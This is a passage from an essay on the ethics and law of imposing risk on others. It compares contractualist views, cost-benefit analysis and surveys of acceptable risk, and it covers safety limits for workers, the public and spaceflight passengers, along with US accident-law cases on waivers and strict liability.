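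According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on her own behalf, and nobody may add up the objections of a group. Killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort would therefore be wrong, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

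When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists have to decide what people's complaints are about. Ex ante contractualists base each person's complaint on their prospects before anyone acts, and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists base complaints on how people can be expected to end up, so whoever will be harmed has a complaint of full strength, even if nobody yet knows who that person is.

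Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism with an example described in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine will save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Under ex post contractualism, we should choose the first, because about 1,000 children would die under the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg. But suppose the choice concerned only one child, Ann. If full health scores 10, death 0, and life with a paralysed leg 8, the second vaccine gives her an expected score of 9.99, and anyone who cared about her would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that we can justify the second vaccine to each of them, including those who die, because it was in every child's interest when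 we had to choose.

The same reasoning permits the cargo flights when everyone benefits, because each resident gains $10 on balance. But ex post contractualism forbids them, because ten people will probably die so that others can save $20 each.

Critics say that the ex post view brings back paralysis, because road traffic and construction also kill people every year. Endörfer thinks they exaggerate. On his version, a complaint has full strength only when it is nearly certain that someone will suffer the harm, so one man may still make toast. Operators can make up for many injuries by paying generously afterwards, and society can let ambulances run red lights because this saves more lives than it takes. Endörfer accepts that other activities that kill a few people for the sake of much smaller benefits to others may have to stop or change. He suggests that perhaps airlines should not fly over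 people's homes. Many people will find this too demanding, but his view is at least consistent about the value of the lives lost.

The ex ante view is also open to objection, because its answers can depend heavily on ignorance. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces somebody else to choose his target. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their reinforced glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will leave those hostages slightly and permanently disfigured, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. But suppose the boxes are painted so that nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on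 the ex ante view the chooser should let someone die to spare 25 people minor injuries. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for risk that reflects what people happen to know. On that view, the person in the weak box would presumably keep her full complaint, since the villain has already put her there. Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist. If they don't, nearly every complaint would have either full strength or none.

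Frick admits that his theory sometimes goes too far. In another of his cases, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety, cutting the risk of a fatal accident for every other miner from 3% to 1%. The trapped man's claim is stronger than any other individual's, so the ex ante view favours rescuing him. With 1,000 other miners, rescuing him would lead to about 20 more deaths on average. Frick thinks that if enough other miners are at risk, we should let the man die, and that contractualism needs to be combined with a principle that counts the total loss of life.

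### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis recommends an activity if its total gains to everyone exceed its total losses, with each uncertain loss multiplied by its probability. The cargo flights pass because they save $200 million and impose risks worth $100 million. This test avoids paralysis because it allows ordinary activities with tiny risks, such as cooking breakfast when there is a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire.

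The best argument for choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths is that it saves lives when officials do so consistently. Hansson gives the example of a region that would have about 300 road deaths a year if seat belts were compulsory and 400 if they were optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so making seat belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. The argument is much weaker for a rare or unique decision, because there may be no long run in which luck evens out.

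Hansson's main objection is that totals don't show who bears the loss. In one of his cases, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if he does not, so minimising expected deaths means sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights. Ex ante contractualism would also protect him, since his danger is far greater than any one neighbour's. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), asks whether the ex ante view really differs from cost-benefit analysis. The two agree when risks and benefits are spread evenly, but they give different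 answers in a case like this.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often reply that governments approve thousands of projects, so people who lose from one will gain from another, and that taxes can correct any remaining unfairness. If this happened reliably, the result would resemble Hansson's fair exchange. But cost-benefit analysis does not require either. A polluting factory can pass the test year after year while the same neighbours breathe its smoke and most of the profits go elsewhere.

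### When only the operator benefits

Now suppose the company's customers all live abroad, so the residents save nothing. The company has a single owner, who makes $200 million from the flights. Each resident still has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the company still expects to kill ten people.

| Answer | Each resident saves $20 | The owner makes $200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | Permits | Permits |
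| Compensation in advance | Permits, since the saving exceeds $10 | Permits if the owner pays each resident $10 |
| Fair exchange | Permits if the system is equitable | Forbids unless residents gain from a wider exchange |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits | Probably permits |
| Ex post contractualism | Forbids | Forbids |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Permits | Permits |

Most people would think that the change matters, but it makes no difference under a threshold, which depends only on the size of each person's risk. Cost-benefit analysis also includes the benefit, but the totals remain $200 million on one side and $100 million on the other.

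Ex ante contractualism gives a more surprising answer for a theory so focused on individuals. It compares burdens one person at a time. If losing $200 million would be worse for the owner than a one-in-a-million risk of death is for any one resident, her complaint outweighs each of theirs, however many residents there are. The residents could propose a rule that lets her fly but makes her pay them, but her $100 million bill would again outweigh each resident's $10. A contractualist can resist this by measuring burdens in well-being, since a very rich owner might hardly notice the money. Endörfer also notes that contractualists let people reject conduct as unfair, whatever its effects on them. Unfairness seems the right objection here, but it does not come from comparing people's prospects.

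Fair exchange and compensation handle the change best. Hansson's test depends on what each resident gets in return, which is nothing unless the owner's flights belong to some wider arrangement that benefits the residents. Compensation in advance would cost the owner $100 million and leave her with a profit of $100 million, while the residents would be no worse off in prospect. But the $10 paid to each resident is only somebody's estimate of what is fair. A resident who would have refused to run the risk for less than $50 still gets $10, and the planes fly over her house whether or not she agrees.

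## How much more risk is accepted when people choose it

The arguments about the cargo flights concern what the residents ought to accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much risk people accept in practice. He assumed that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and costs through trial, error and correction. If so, old accident records should show what balance people wanted. Economists call this method revealed preferences.

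Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for several activities and plotted them against the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, to be roughly what a participant spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as living with the hazards of electricity generation, to be what it added to a person's income. On logarithmic scales, the voluntary activities seemed to lie along one line and the involuntary ones along a parallel line far below it. Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

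Otway and Cohen, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, fitted new lines to Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). Voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, and involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power. The lines are not parallel, so no single ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk applies at every level of benefit. Each doubling of the benefit divides the ratio by about 18 (2 to the power of 4.2), and beyond the point where the lines cross, people would be accepting more involuntary risk than voluntary risk. They thought that choice and personal control probably do affect what people accept, but that any number taken from these data was speculative.

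Starr's involuntary line rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Driving and flying are odd things to call involuntary. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen left it out. They admitted that so few points could not really support any curve, because moving one could change the result completely. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output instead and got about $100. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, but most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work. When they subtracted $2 an hour for that, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger.

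Better data would not have solved the main problem, which is that accident records don't show whether people agreed to the risks they faced. Someone who lived beside a coal-fired power station in 1969 may have hated the smoke and had no way to stop it. Starr's method would still count her exposure as a risk society had accepted.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues instead surveyed people about 30 activities and technologies. The 76 participants were drawn from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and its members' families. Some rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. All of them then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. They could also say that a higher risk would be acceptable. The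 researchers divided each risk score by this adjustment to get an acceptable level of risk. Finally, participants rated every item on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk was, how new it was and how much people dreaded it.

Participants in the 1978 survey wanted less risk in half of their judgements. They would accept somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, which loosely agrees with Starr. But voluntariness had almost no relation to how risky an activity seemed. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the survey, gives the 1978 correlation as 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread.

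The nine ratings were so strongly correlated that two combined scales captured most of the variation. One scale, unknown risk, separates new and poorly understood hazards from old and familiar ones. The other, dread risk, is higher for hazards that seem catastrophic or likely to kill. In 1978 voluntariness belonged almost entirely to the unknown risk scale. In a later review, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein note that people also tend to see voluntary hazards as controllable and well known. Skiing differs from nuclear power in all these ways, so the effect Starr attributed to voluntariness could have come from familiarity or control. Dread best predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard.

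Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed 75 Americans online in 2013, after removing eight who had not read the instructions. The participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the 1978 group, with a correlation of 0.83, but they called 66% of the risks acceptable, up from 40%, and wanted only 26% reduced. Voluntariness now contributed about equally to the unknown and dread scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also estimated the effect of voluntariness while holding the other eight characteristics constant. Each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added 10.2 points to an activity's perceived risk, a substantial effect given that average risk scores ran from 17 to 77. If the effect is real, the difference in voluntariness between skiing and nuclear power would add about 36 points. Voluntariness therefore still matters after accounting for dread and unfamiliarity, but the evidence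 is weak. The model used nine overlapping ratings of only 30 activities, so its estimates are unstable. It also implied that people see hazards as riskier when they have *more* control over them, the reverse of what psychologists usually expect.

People are not necessarily less willing to accept a risk that seems larger, and the new survey gives Starr little support on acceptance. Participants considered skiing the most voluntary of the 30 activities and pesticides one of the least. Yet those who had rated risks gave skiing the lowest acceptable level of risk, 2.4, and pesticides one of the highest, 44.5. They wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer but thought handguns were already roughly safe enough. These answers seem unlikely to reflect settled opinions. Participants in a pilot study had found the question taxing, and some in the main survey may have struggled to answer it.

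### What "voluntary" stands for

Since the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the line between voluntary and involuntary risks is much less clear than it looks. Nearly every exposure involves some choice. A person who breathes smog in Los Angeles could live elsewhere, and an airline passenger chose to buy a ticket, yet people often describe both risks as involuntary. Sunstein thinks that when people call a risk voluntary, they usually mean that those who run it know about it and could avoid it easily. Knowledge and ease of avoidance are matters of degree, so on his view voluntariness is too.

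The 2013 ratings fit this argument well. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), motor vehicles scored 3.04, commercial aviation 2.88 and surgery 3.99. Participants rated surgery as less voluntary than flying, even though surgeons need a patient's formal consent and airlines don't need a passenger's. They may have been thinking about how easily a person could do without an operation.

Sunstein's analysis can also help a regulator choose a remedy, because it distinguishes between risks that would otherwise all be called "involuntary". If workers don't know that a solvent is toxic, a warning may be enough. If they know but would lose their jobs by refusing to use it, a warning does little, and the regulator may need to make the employer provide ventilation.

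However, good information and real alternatives are part of what makes consent valid, so Sunstein has partly explained why consent matters rather than shown that it doesn't. They also don't amount to consent on their own. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will fire a rifle across her garden at noon. She knows the danger and can avoid it by staying indoors for a minute. She still hasn't volunteered for anything, and if she stays indoors she gives up the use of her own garden. Whether she has to do so depends on her rights as well as on what she knows and how easily she can move.

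Sunstein's conclusion matters for how governments spend money on safety. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials overreact to unlikely but striking dangers such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about voluntary risks such as driving and smoking. A regulator whose only aim was to save the most lives would spend each dollar where it saved the most, whether or not the people in danger had chosen the risk. A review of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he almost always tries to turn ethical questions into scientific ones. The objection has force here because statistics can show that a dollar would save more smokers than neighbours of a reactor, but not whether the neighbours have a stronger claim to protection.

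American regulators value chosen and imposed risks almost equally in at least some cases. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies that found workers earned about $61 more a year for facing a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident. A hundred thousand such workers would together receive $6.1 million for one expected death. Agencies build on these studies when they decide, for example, that it is worth spending about $60 to remove an equal risk from arsenic in drinking water, even though the people drinking the water, unlike the workers, never agreed to the risk.

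### Limits for workers and for the public

Other official limits are stricter for the public. The table shows the figures usually quoted for three systems: the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which most countries broadly follow; the guidelines of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety; and American rules for commercial space launches.

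| System | Participants | Members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation dose per year | 20 millisieverts for workers, averaged over five years | 1 millisievert |
| HSE limit of tolerable risk: chance of death per year | 1 in 1,000 for workers | 1 in 10,000 |
| US commercial launches: chance of death or serious injury per launch | No limit for private passengers | 1 in 1,000,000 for any individual |

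Radiation limits are 20 times higher for workers than for the public, and limits in the HSE's guidelines are ten times higher. Both ratios are far below Starr's 1,000.

The HSE calls such risks "tolerable". *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) explains that a tolerable risk is accepted for the time being, until a better trade-off is available. Employers normally have to reduce risks further if they reasonably can. The HSE regards a risk of about one in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public, so it treats the two groups the same when the risk is small enough.

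The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to consider what counts as an acceptable risk after a court case about emissions of vinyl chloride, a gas that can cause cancer. Fischhoff recounts that the EPA surveyed existing standards and could not identify one level of risk that was acceptable in every case. Instead, it listed considerations, one of which was whether people accept the risk voluntarily. Others included whether anyone compensates them, how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, how familiar the risk is, and what the alternatives are.

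Fischhoff objects that a fixed limit for the public ignores what each person gets in return. For example, a regulator might allow a factory's emissions if someone living at its boundary for 70 years would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying from them. The same limit applies to a middle-aged employee who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute, and to a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened. Fischhoff would accept a technology only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. That would protect the child better than a test that compares total benefits with total risks. But Fischhoff concedes that nobody could ask everyone about everything, so somebody would have to judge whether people benefit, as with Hansson's fair exchange.

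### Rocket passengers and people on the ground

American law on commercial spaceflight distinguishes much more sharply between people who choose a risk and people who don't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches and re-entries, must protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, but since 2004 Congress has barred it from making most rules for the safety of the people on board. Congress meant the ban to last eight years and to let a new industry develop with less regulation. It has extended the ban several times, most recently to 1 January 2028.

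Passengers get information instead. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* lists what an operator must tell them in writing: that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people, what the known hazards are, that there may be unknown ones, and how safe this vehicle and similar ones have been. The operator must explain technical points clearly and let passengers ask questions, and it must keep their signed consent forms. The FAA checks all this before launch. Passengers must also sign a waiver of claims against the operator and the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

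The FAA regulates the crew mainly to protect people outside the vehicle. Pilots need qualifications, training and medical checks because a pilot who loses control could crash into a town. The operator must provide life support and fire suppression, and complete a test flight before carrying passengers. These rules make passengers safer too, though the law sets no limit on their chance of dying.

The usual limit is a one-in-a-million chance that a launch will kill or seriously injure any particular person on the ground. For the public as a whole, the limit is one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. An operator that cannot show it meets these limits may have to change the route, clear people from the area or abandon the launch.

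Nobody can yet tell a commercial spaceflight passenger accurately how much danger she is accepting. By May 2025 there had been one catastrophic failure in 36 American commercial suborbital flights with people on board, a rate of 2.78%. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. Commercial orbital flights had had no catastrophic failures. With so few suborbital flights, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from below 0.1% to about 14%. A passenger can understand that the risk is very uncertain and agree to it anyway, but her consent is less informed than that of a natalizumab patient whose doctor has data from thousands of other people.

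Even under the ban, the FAA may protect consenting passengers by prohibiting a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of death or serious injury. It issued no new rules after the 2014 crash, and the accident investigators did not recommend any. A government that followed Mill strictly would not need this exception when everyone on board had understood the risk, but it could still require operators to tell later passengers what had gone wrong.

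The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. That year the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recommended that Congress let the ban expire, in an independent assessment that Congress had required the FAA to commission. An FAA advisory committee of industry representatives and other experts disagreed. It reported in April 2025 that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry was still at an early stage of development. It recommended better measures of when the industry would be ready for regulation, and a permanent committee to advise the FAA. The FAA used to have such a committee but disbanded it in 2025.

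Congress must now decide whether to extend the ban again. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated in November, sets out the main arguments. Supporters of an extension say that companies should first agree on voluntary safety standards, which would inform official rules. Critics reply that companies have been slow to write such standards despite years of extensions, and that letting the ban expire would give them a reason to hurry. Some people in the industry also doubt that the FAA has enough staff and money. Others would prefer to develop rules carefully before a fatal accident, which they worry would push the government into making them hastily. In 2024 the FAA expected its first rules to take effect around April 2028 if Congress let the ban end.

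Most of these arguments are about timing and competence. If a passenger's consent were enough to rule out safety regulation, it would still be enough once the industry matured, and Congress could make the ban permanent. Congress called the ban a "learning period", which suggests it wanted to help a new industry at least as much as to respect passengers' choices. Consent makes that policy easier to defend, because the people bearing most of the danger have agreed to it.

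### Other reasons to protect the public more

Lower limits for the public might have nothing to do with consent. A regulator who cared only about the total number of deaths might set a lower limit for the public because it is a much larger group than workers. If a million workers each faced the HSE's maximum risk of 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 would die each year. If 60 million members of the public each faced 1 in 10,000, about 6,000 would die.

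The number of people exposed cannot explain the rules for rockets, however. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270, which permits about 0.015 expected deaths per mission with four people on board. The limit for the entire public is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, about 150 times lower, even though far more people live near the flight path than travel in the capsule.

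Another reason is that the public includes children, who are generally more vulnerable to radiation and have longer to develop cancer. People can also be exposed to a public source of radiation all their lives, whereas workers eventually retire. A worker who received the maximum dose for 45 years would accumulate 900 millisieverts, and a member of the public who received the maximum for 70 years would accumulate 70. Even if each millisievert did three times as much damage to the member of the public, the worker's limit would allow about four times as much harm. That assumption is generous, because people are children for only part of those 70 years. Children's vulnerability probably explains only part of the difference. It explains even less of the difference for rockets, because falling debris is about as dangerous to an adult as to a child.

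Workers are also paid, and employers can monitor them. A radiation worker wears a badge that records her dose, and her employer can move her to other work before she reaches the limit. It would be very difficult to do this for everyone who lives near a nuclear plant, so a lower limit for the public leaves a sensible margin for error. Pay helps to answer the objection that workers bear the danger while others benefit. If extra pay rose in proportion to risk, the figure of $61 for a 1-in-100,000 risk would become $6,100 a year for a worker at the HSE's limit. But space tourists pay to fly, and the law still allows them to face far more danger than people on the ground.

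Tourists do benefit from what they pay for, so benefit is harder to separate from consent in their case. Radiation rules help a little to separate the two. The usual dose limits do not apply to patients, even unconscious ones who cannot agree to a scan, because doctors are supposed to weigh each patient's dose against its medical value. Benefit to the person at risk can therefore justify an exception to a limit without her consent, at least in an emergency. Benefit explains the rules for radiation workers less easily, because they gain nothing from the radiation itself and benefit only through their jobs, which they can refuse.

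The remaining possibility is that the public is cheaper to protect. Operators can launch over the sea, close nearby areas and destroy a rocket that goes off course. Making the rocket as safe as an airliner would cost far more and might be impossible with present technology. A cost-benefit analyst who thought consent was irrelevant could therefore still recommend much stricter limits on risk to people on the ground than to people on board. Telling whether consent or cost explains the difference requires cases where protecting bystanders is expensive. The Antwerp polio trial is one, but international rules gave the researchers another reason to confine their volunteers.

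## How accident law treats participants and bystanders

A plane that crashes into a street can injure both a passenger and a person at home. Accident law allows a closer comparison of participants and bystanders than safety limits do, because a court may have to decide who pays each of them for harm from the same event. The usual rule is negligence, under which an injured person can recover money only from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability allows her to recover even if the person who injured her took reasonable care.

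### Signing away the right to sue

Under the defence of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it. She can accept the danger by her conduct, for example by mounting a horse after the stable has warned her that it bolts. But accepting that risk does not mean accepting the risk of a rotten saddle strap. Businesses use signed waivers to exclude claims over their own carelessness as well.

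In June 1956, Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles, in great pain and under sedation. He signed an admission form that released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them with due care. Tunkl later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant. All seven judges of the California Supreme Court still held that the release was invalid.

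Justice Tobriner (1963), in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California*, had no objection to people accepting risks in return for something they wanted. But he noted that courts had refused to enforce releases from liability in contracts with certain features. In these contracts, a business of a kind the state commonly regulates offers the public an important service that some people cannot do without. The business has far more bargaining power than its customers, gives them a standard form with no option of paying more to keep their right to sue, and takes control of their bodies or property. Only some of these features were needed to make a release unenforceable. The hospital's contract had all of them, and patients could not negotiate its terms at admission.

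The hospital argued that paying claims would divert money from research, and that experimental treatment has no settled standards of care. Tobriner answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect the treatment's experimental nature. The hospital therefore could not make Tunkl accept the risk of careless treatment as a condition of admission, though he still bore the risk that careful treatment would fail.

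The refusal to enforce Tunkl's release conflicts less with respect for consent than it first appears to, because the judges doubted that a sick man with no real alternative had accepted it voluntarily. A defender of free contract could object that a poor patient might rather have a cheap bed and no right to sue than no bed at all. A hospital could meet that objection by offering patients both terms at different prices, and Tobriner counted the lack of such an offer against the hospital in this case. He also gave a reason unrelated to Tunkl's choice, that many other people depend on hospitals being careful.

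Courts have since become more willing to enforce waivers. According to *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability*, judges now typically ask whether a waiver is "unconscionable", which requires both extreme unfairness and a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and they usually enforce the waiver. A rocket passenger's waiver would be easier to defend than Tunkl's even under the 1963 approach, because nobody needs a trip to space.

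### People who never bought anything

A carmaker could offer a buyer a discount for giving up some of her legal claims against it. It can't make that offer to whoever will be driving in the opposite lane two years later, and the buyer has no authority to accept for that driver.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that nineteenth-century courts generally let people sue over a defective product only if they had a contract with the seller. This left strangers worse off than customers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court abandoned the contract requirement for negligence claims, so that even a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer of a defective car. By the 1960s, courts were holding manufacturers strictly liable for defects, but it was unclear whether this rule also protected bystanders.

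Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon in March 1962. Six weeks later, a driver behind her saw sparks under the car before it swerved into the oncoming lane and struck Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that either bad fastenings or faulty metal had caused the drive shaft to come loose before the collision. The trial judge dismissed both women's claims against the manufacturer and the dealer, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1969.

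In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), Justice Peters reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable manufacturer, whereas bystanders ordinarily can do neither. He thought any legal distinction between them should favour the bystander. The inspection argument is weak here, since few buyers would notice a badly fastened drive shaft. The argument about choice is stronger, because Elmore could have bought a different car, while Waters had no say in what other people drove.

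The court gave bystanders the same protection as buyers. It had already ruled that manufacturers and dealers could not use the terms of a sale to escape strict liability, so Elmore could not have given up her protection in exchange for a lower price. For defective products, then, a buyer's agreement to bear the risk makes little difference.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts distinguish more sharply between participants and bystanders when an activity remains dangerous however careful everyone is. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law that does not itself bind judges, sets out two tests in a section reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

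- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care; and
- it is "not one of common usage".

Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The previous Restatement, quoted in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007), had judges weigh a longer list of factors, including whether the activity suited its location and its value to the community. The new version drops community value, so an operator cannot avoid paying by showing that the work was useful.

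Strict liability usually does not protect customers. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes a 2005 draft that excludes people hurt because they approached a dangerous activity or animal to get some benefit from it. If an animal escapes from a zoo and injures a neighbour, the zoo must pay even if its keepers were careful, but an injured visitor has to prove negligence. Likewise, some states hold airlines strictly liable for damage on the ground but not for injuries to passengers.

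The draft bases the exception on benefit, so a zoo visitor falls under it whether or not she understood the danger. The two rules for one plane crash are therefore weaker evidence that consent matters than they seem. Consent has a larger role in deciding whether an injured person can recover anything. A doctor who did not warn a patient about the basic risks of a treatment may be liable for negligence, and a passenger who knew she was boarding an experimental aircraft may, in some states, have no claim of any kind.

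In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that people have a right to compensation for harm from *nonreciprocal* risks, which are greater than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. He used this right to explain strict liability without relying on consent or social benefit. A pilot endangers the homeowners below, who do not endanger him. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a mid-air collision one pilot can recover from the other only by proving negligence.

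Fletcher applied the idea to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although it was his independent contractors who had been negligent. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many neighbours had reservoirs and so exposed each other to the same danger. Under his principle, each person is entitled to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Someone who creates more than the usual risk may carry on if society needs the activity, but must compensate the people it injures. This resembles Hansson's fair exchange of risks, but Hansson used the idea to decide whether people may impose a risk at all.

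Fletcher's reciprocity principle does not fit every case. A pedestrian hit by a careful driver usually has no claim, though people on foot are hardly a danger to cars. Fletcher could reply that most pedestrians also drive, but some never do. Slavny (2024) rejects the principle in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, arguing that how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity matter more. Both considerations also favour the homeowner under a flight path, so the plane crash case does not show which theory is right.

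Shavell (2018) found that only the United States limits strict liability to uncommon activities, and calls this a serious mistake because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. A person whose house is hit by a plane is still a bystander, for example, but according to Simons, flying now meets neither of the Restatement's tests, and the drafters left open whether airlines should be strictly liable for damage on the ground.

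### Risks that the price leaves out

Economists have a different reason for making firms pay for harm to strangers. Suppose a company spends $700 to fumigate a house, and the customer would value the job at $1,000 if it were safe. But the gas has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing the customer and a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing a neighbour. If each expected death counts as a loss of $10 million, as it did for the cargo flights, each job imposes an expected loss of $100 on the customer and $500 on the neighbours.

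A customer who knows her own risk will pay at most $900. If a $60 filter could remove that risk, the company would have good reason to fit it without any law requiring it, because she would then pay up to $100 more. The neighbours' risk does not affect what she will pay, so the job goes ahead at some price between $700 and $900. She and the company gain $200 between them, while the neighbours lose $500.

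Now suppose the company is strictly liable to the neighbours, and that spending $60 to seal the house better would cut their risk by 90%.

| Per job | No liability | Strict liability, no extra sealing | Strict liability, better sealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the work | $700 | $700 | $760 |
| Expected payments to neighbours | $0 | $500 | $50 |
| Company's total cost | $700 | $1,200 | $810 |
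| Most the customer will pay | $900 | $900 | $900 |

The company would have to stop without the extra sealing, but with it the work is still profitable and everyone together gains $90 per job. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) makes the same point about steam trains whose sparks set fire to crops. A ban would stop the trains even if they were worth more than the crops, but a railway that must pay for the fires will keep running if it can cover the cost.

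Negligence law would also lead the company to seal the house, because a court would probably find it careless not to spend $60 to prevent $450 of expected harm. But the company would then not have to pay for the remaining $50 of expected harm. It could profitably sell the service for $780 to a customer willing to pay only $800, even though the two of them would gain $40 between them and the neighbours would lose $50. Strict liability would prevent that sale. Simons explains that courts find it very hard to judge whether a careful firm should carry on an activity at all, or carry on so much of it, and strict liability leaves that judgement to the firm.

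In theory, the neighbours could pay the company $60 to seal the house. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the same efficient result whoever was liable. In practice, the neighbours would have to find out about the gas, agree on how to share the bill and repeat the process for the next house. They would also be paying for protection from a danger somebody else created.

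The customer's part of the example holds only if she knows the risk. If she thinks the gas is harmless, she will pay up to $1,000, and the company gains nothing from making the job safer for her.

### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Liability influences a firm only up to the value of its assets. A chemical company with $50 million in assets might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so spending $500,000 a year to prevent the accident would be worthwhile. But the company can lose only $50 million, so its victims would recover half a cent for each dollar they lost, and its expected liability is $5,000 a year. If it cared only about profit, it would spend no more than that on prevention.

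Wentworth suggests that when a product's user could do more damage than he could pay for, the seller should cover the rest. That helps if the seller is much richer than the user, but the seller can go bankrupt too. Compulsory insurance further increases the amount available to pay for damage, because an insurer collects premiums from many firms.

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cap the nuclear industry's liability and ensure that money would be available for victims. Under the current rules for large reactors, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This brings the total available to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge.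 Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because owners need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, the full contribution would take more than six years.

After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it much easier for victims to claim. The Act does less to encourage prevention, because the owner of the reactor that failed contributes no more per reactor to the shared fund than owners whose reactors ran safely. The owner of the failed reactor would probably lose an expensive plant, which is a strong reason to be careful, but it would have that reason even without any liability to the neighbours.

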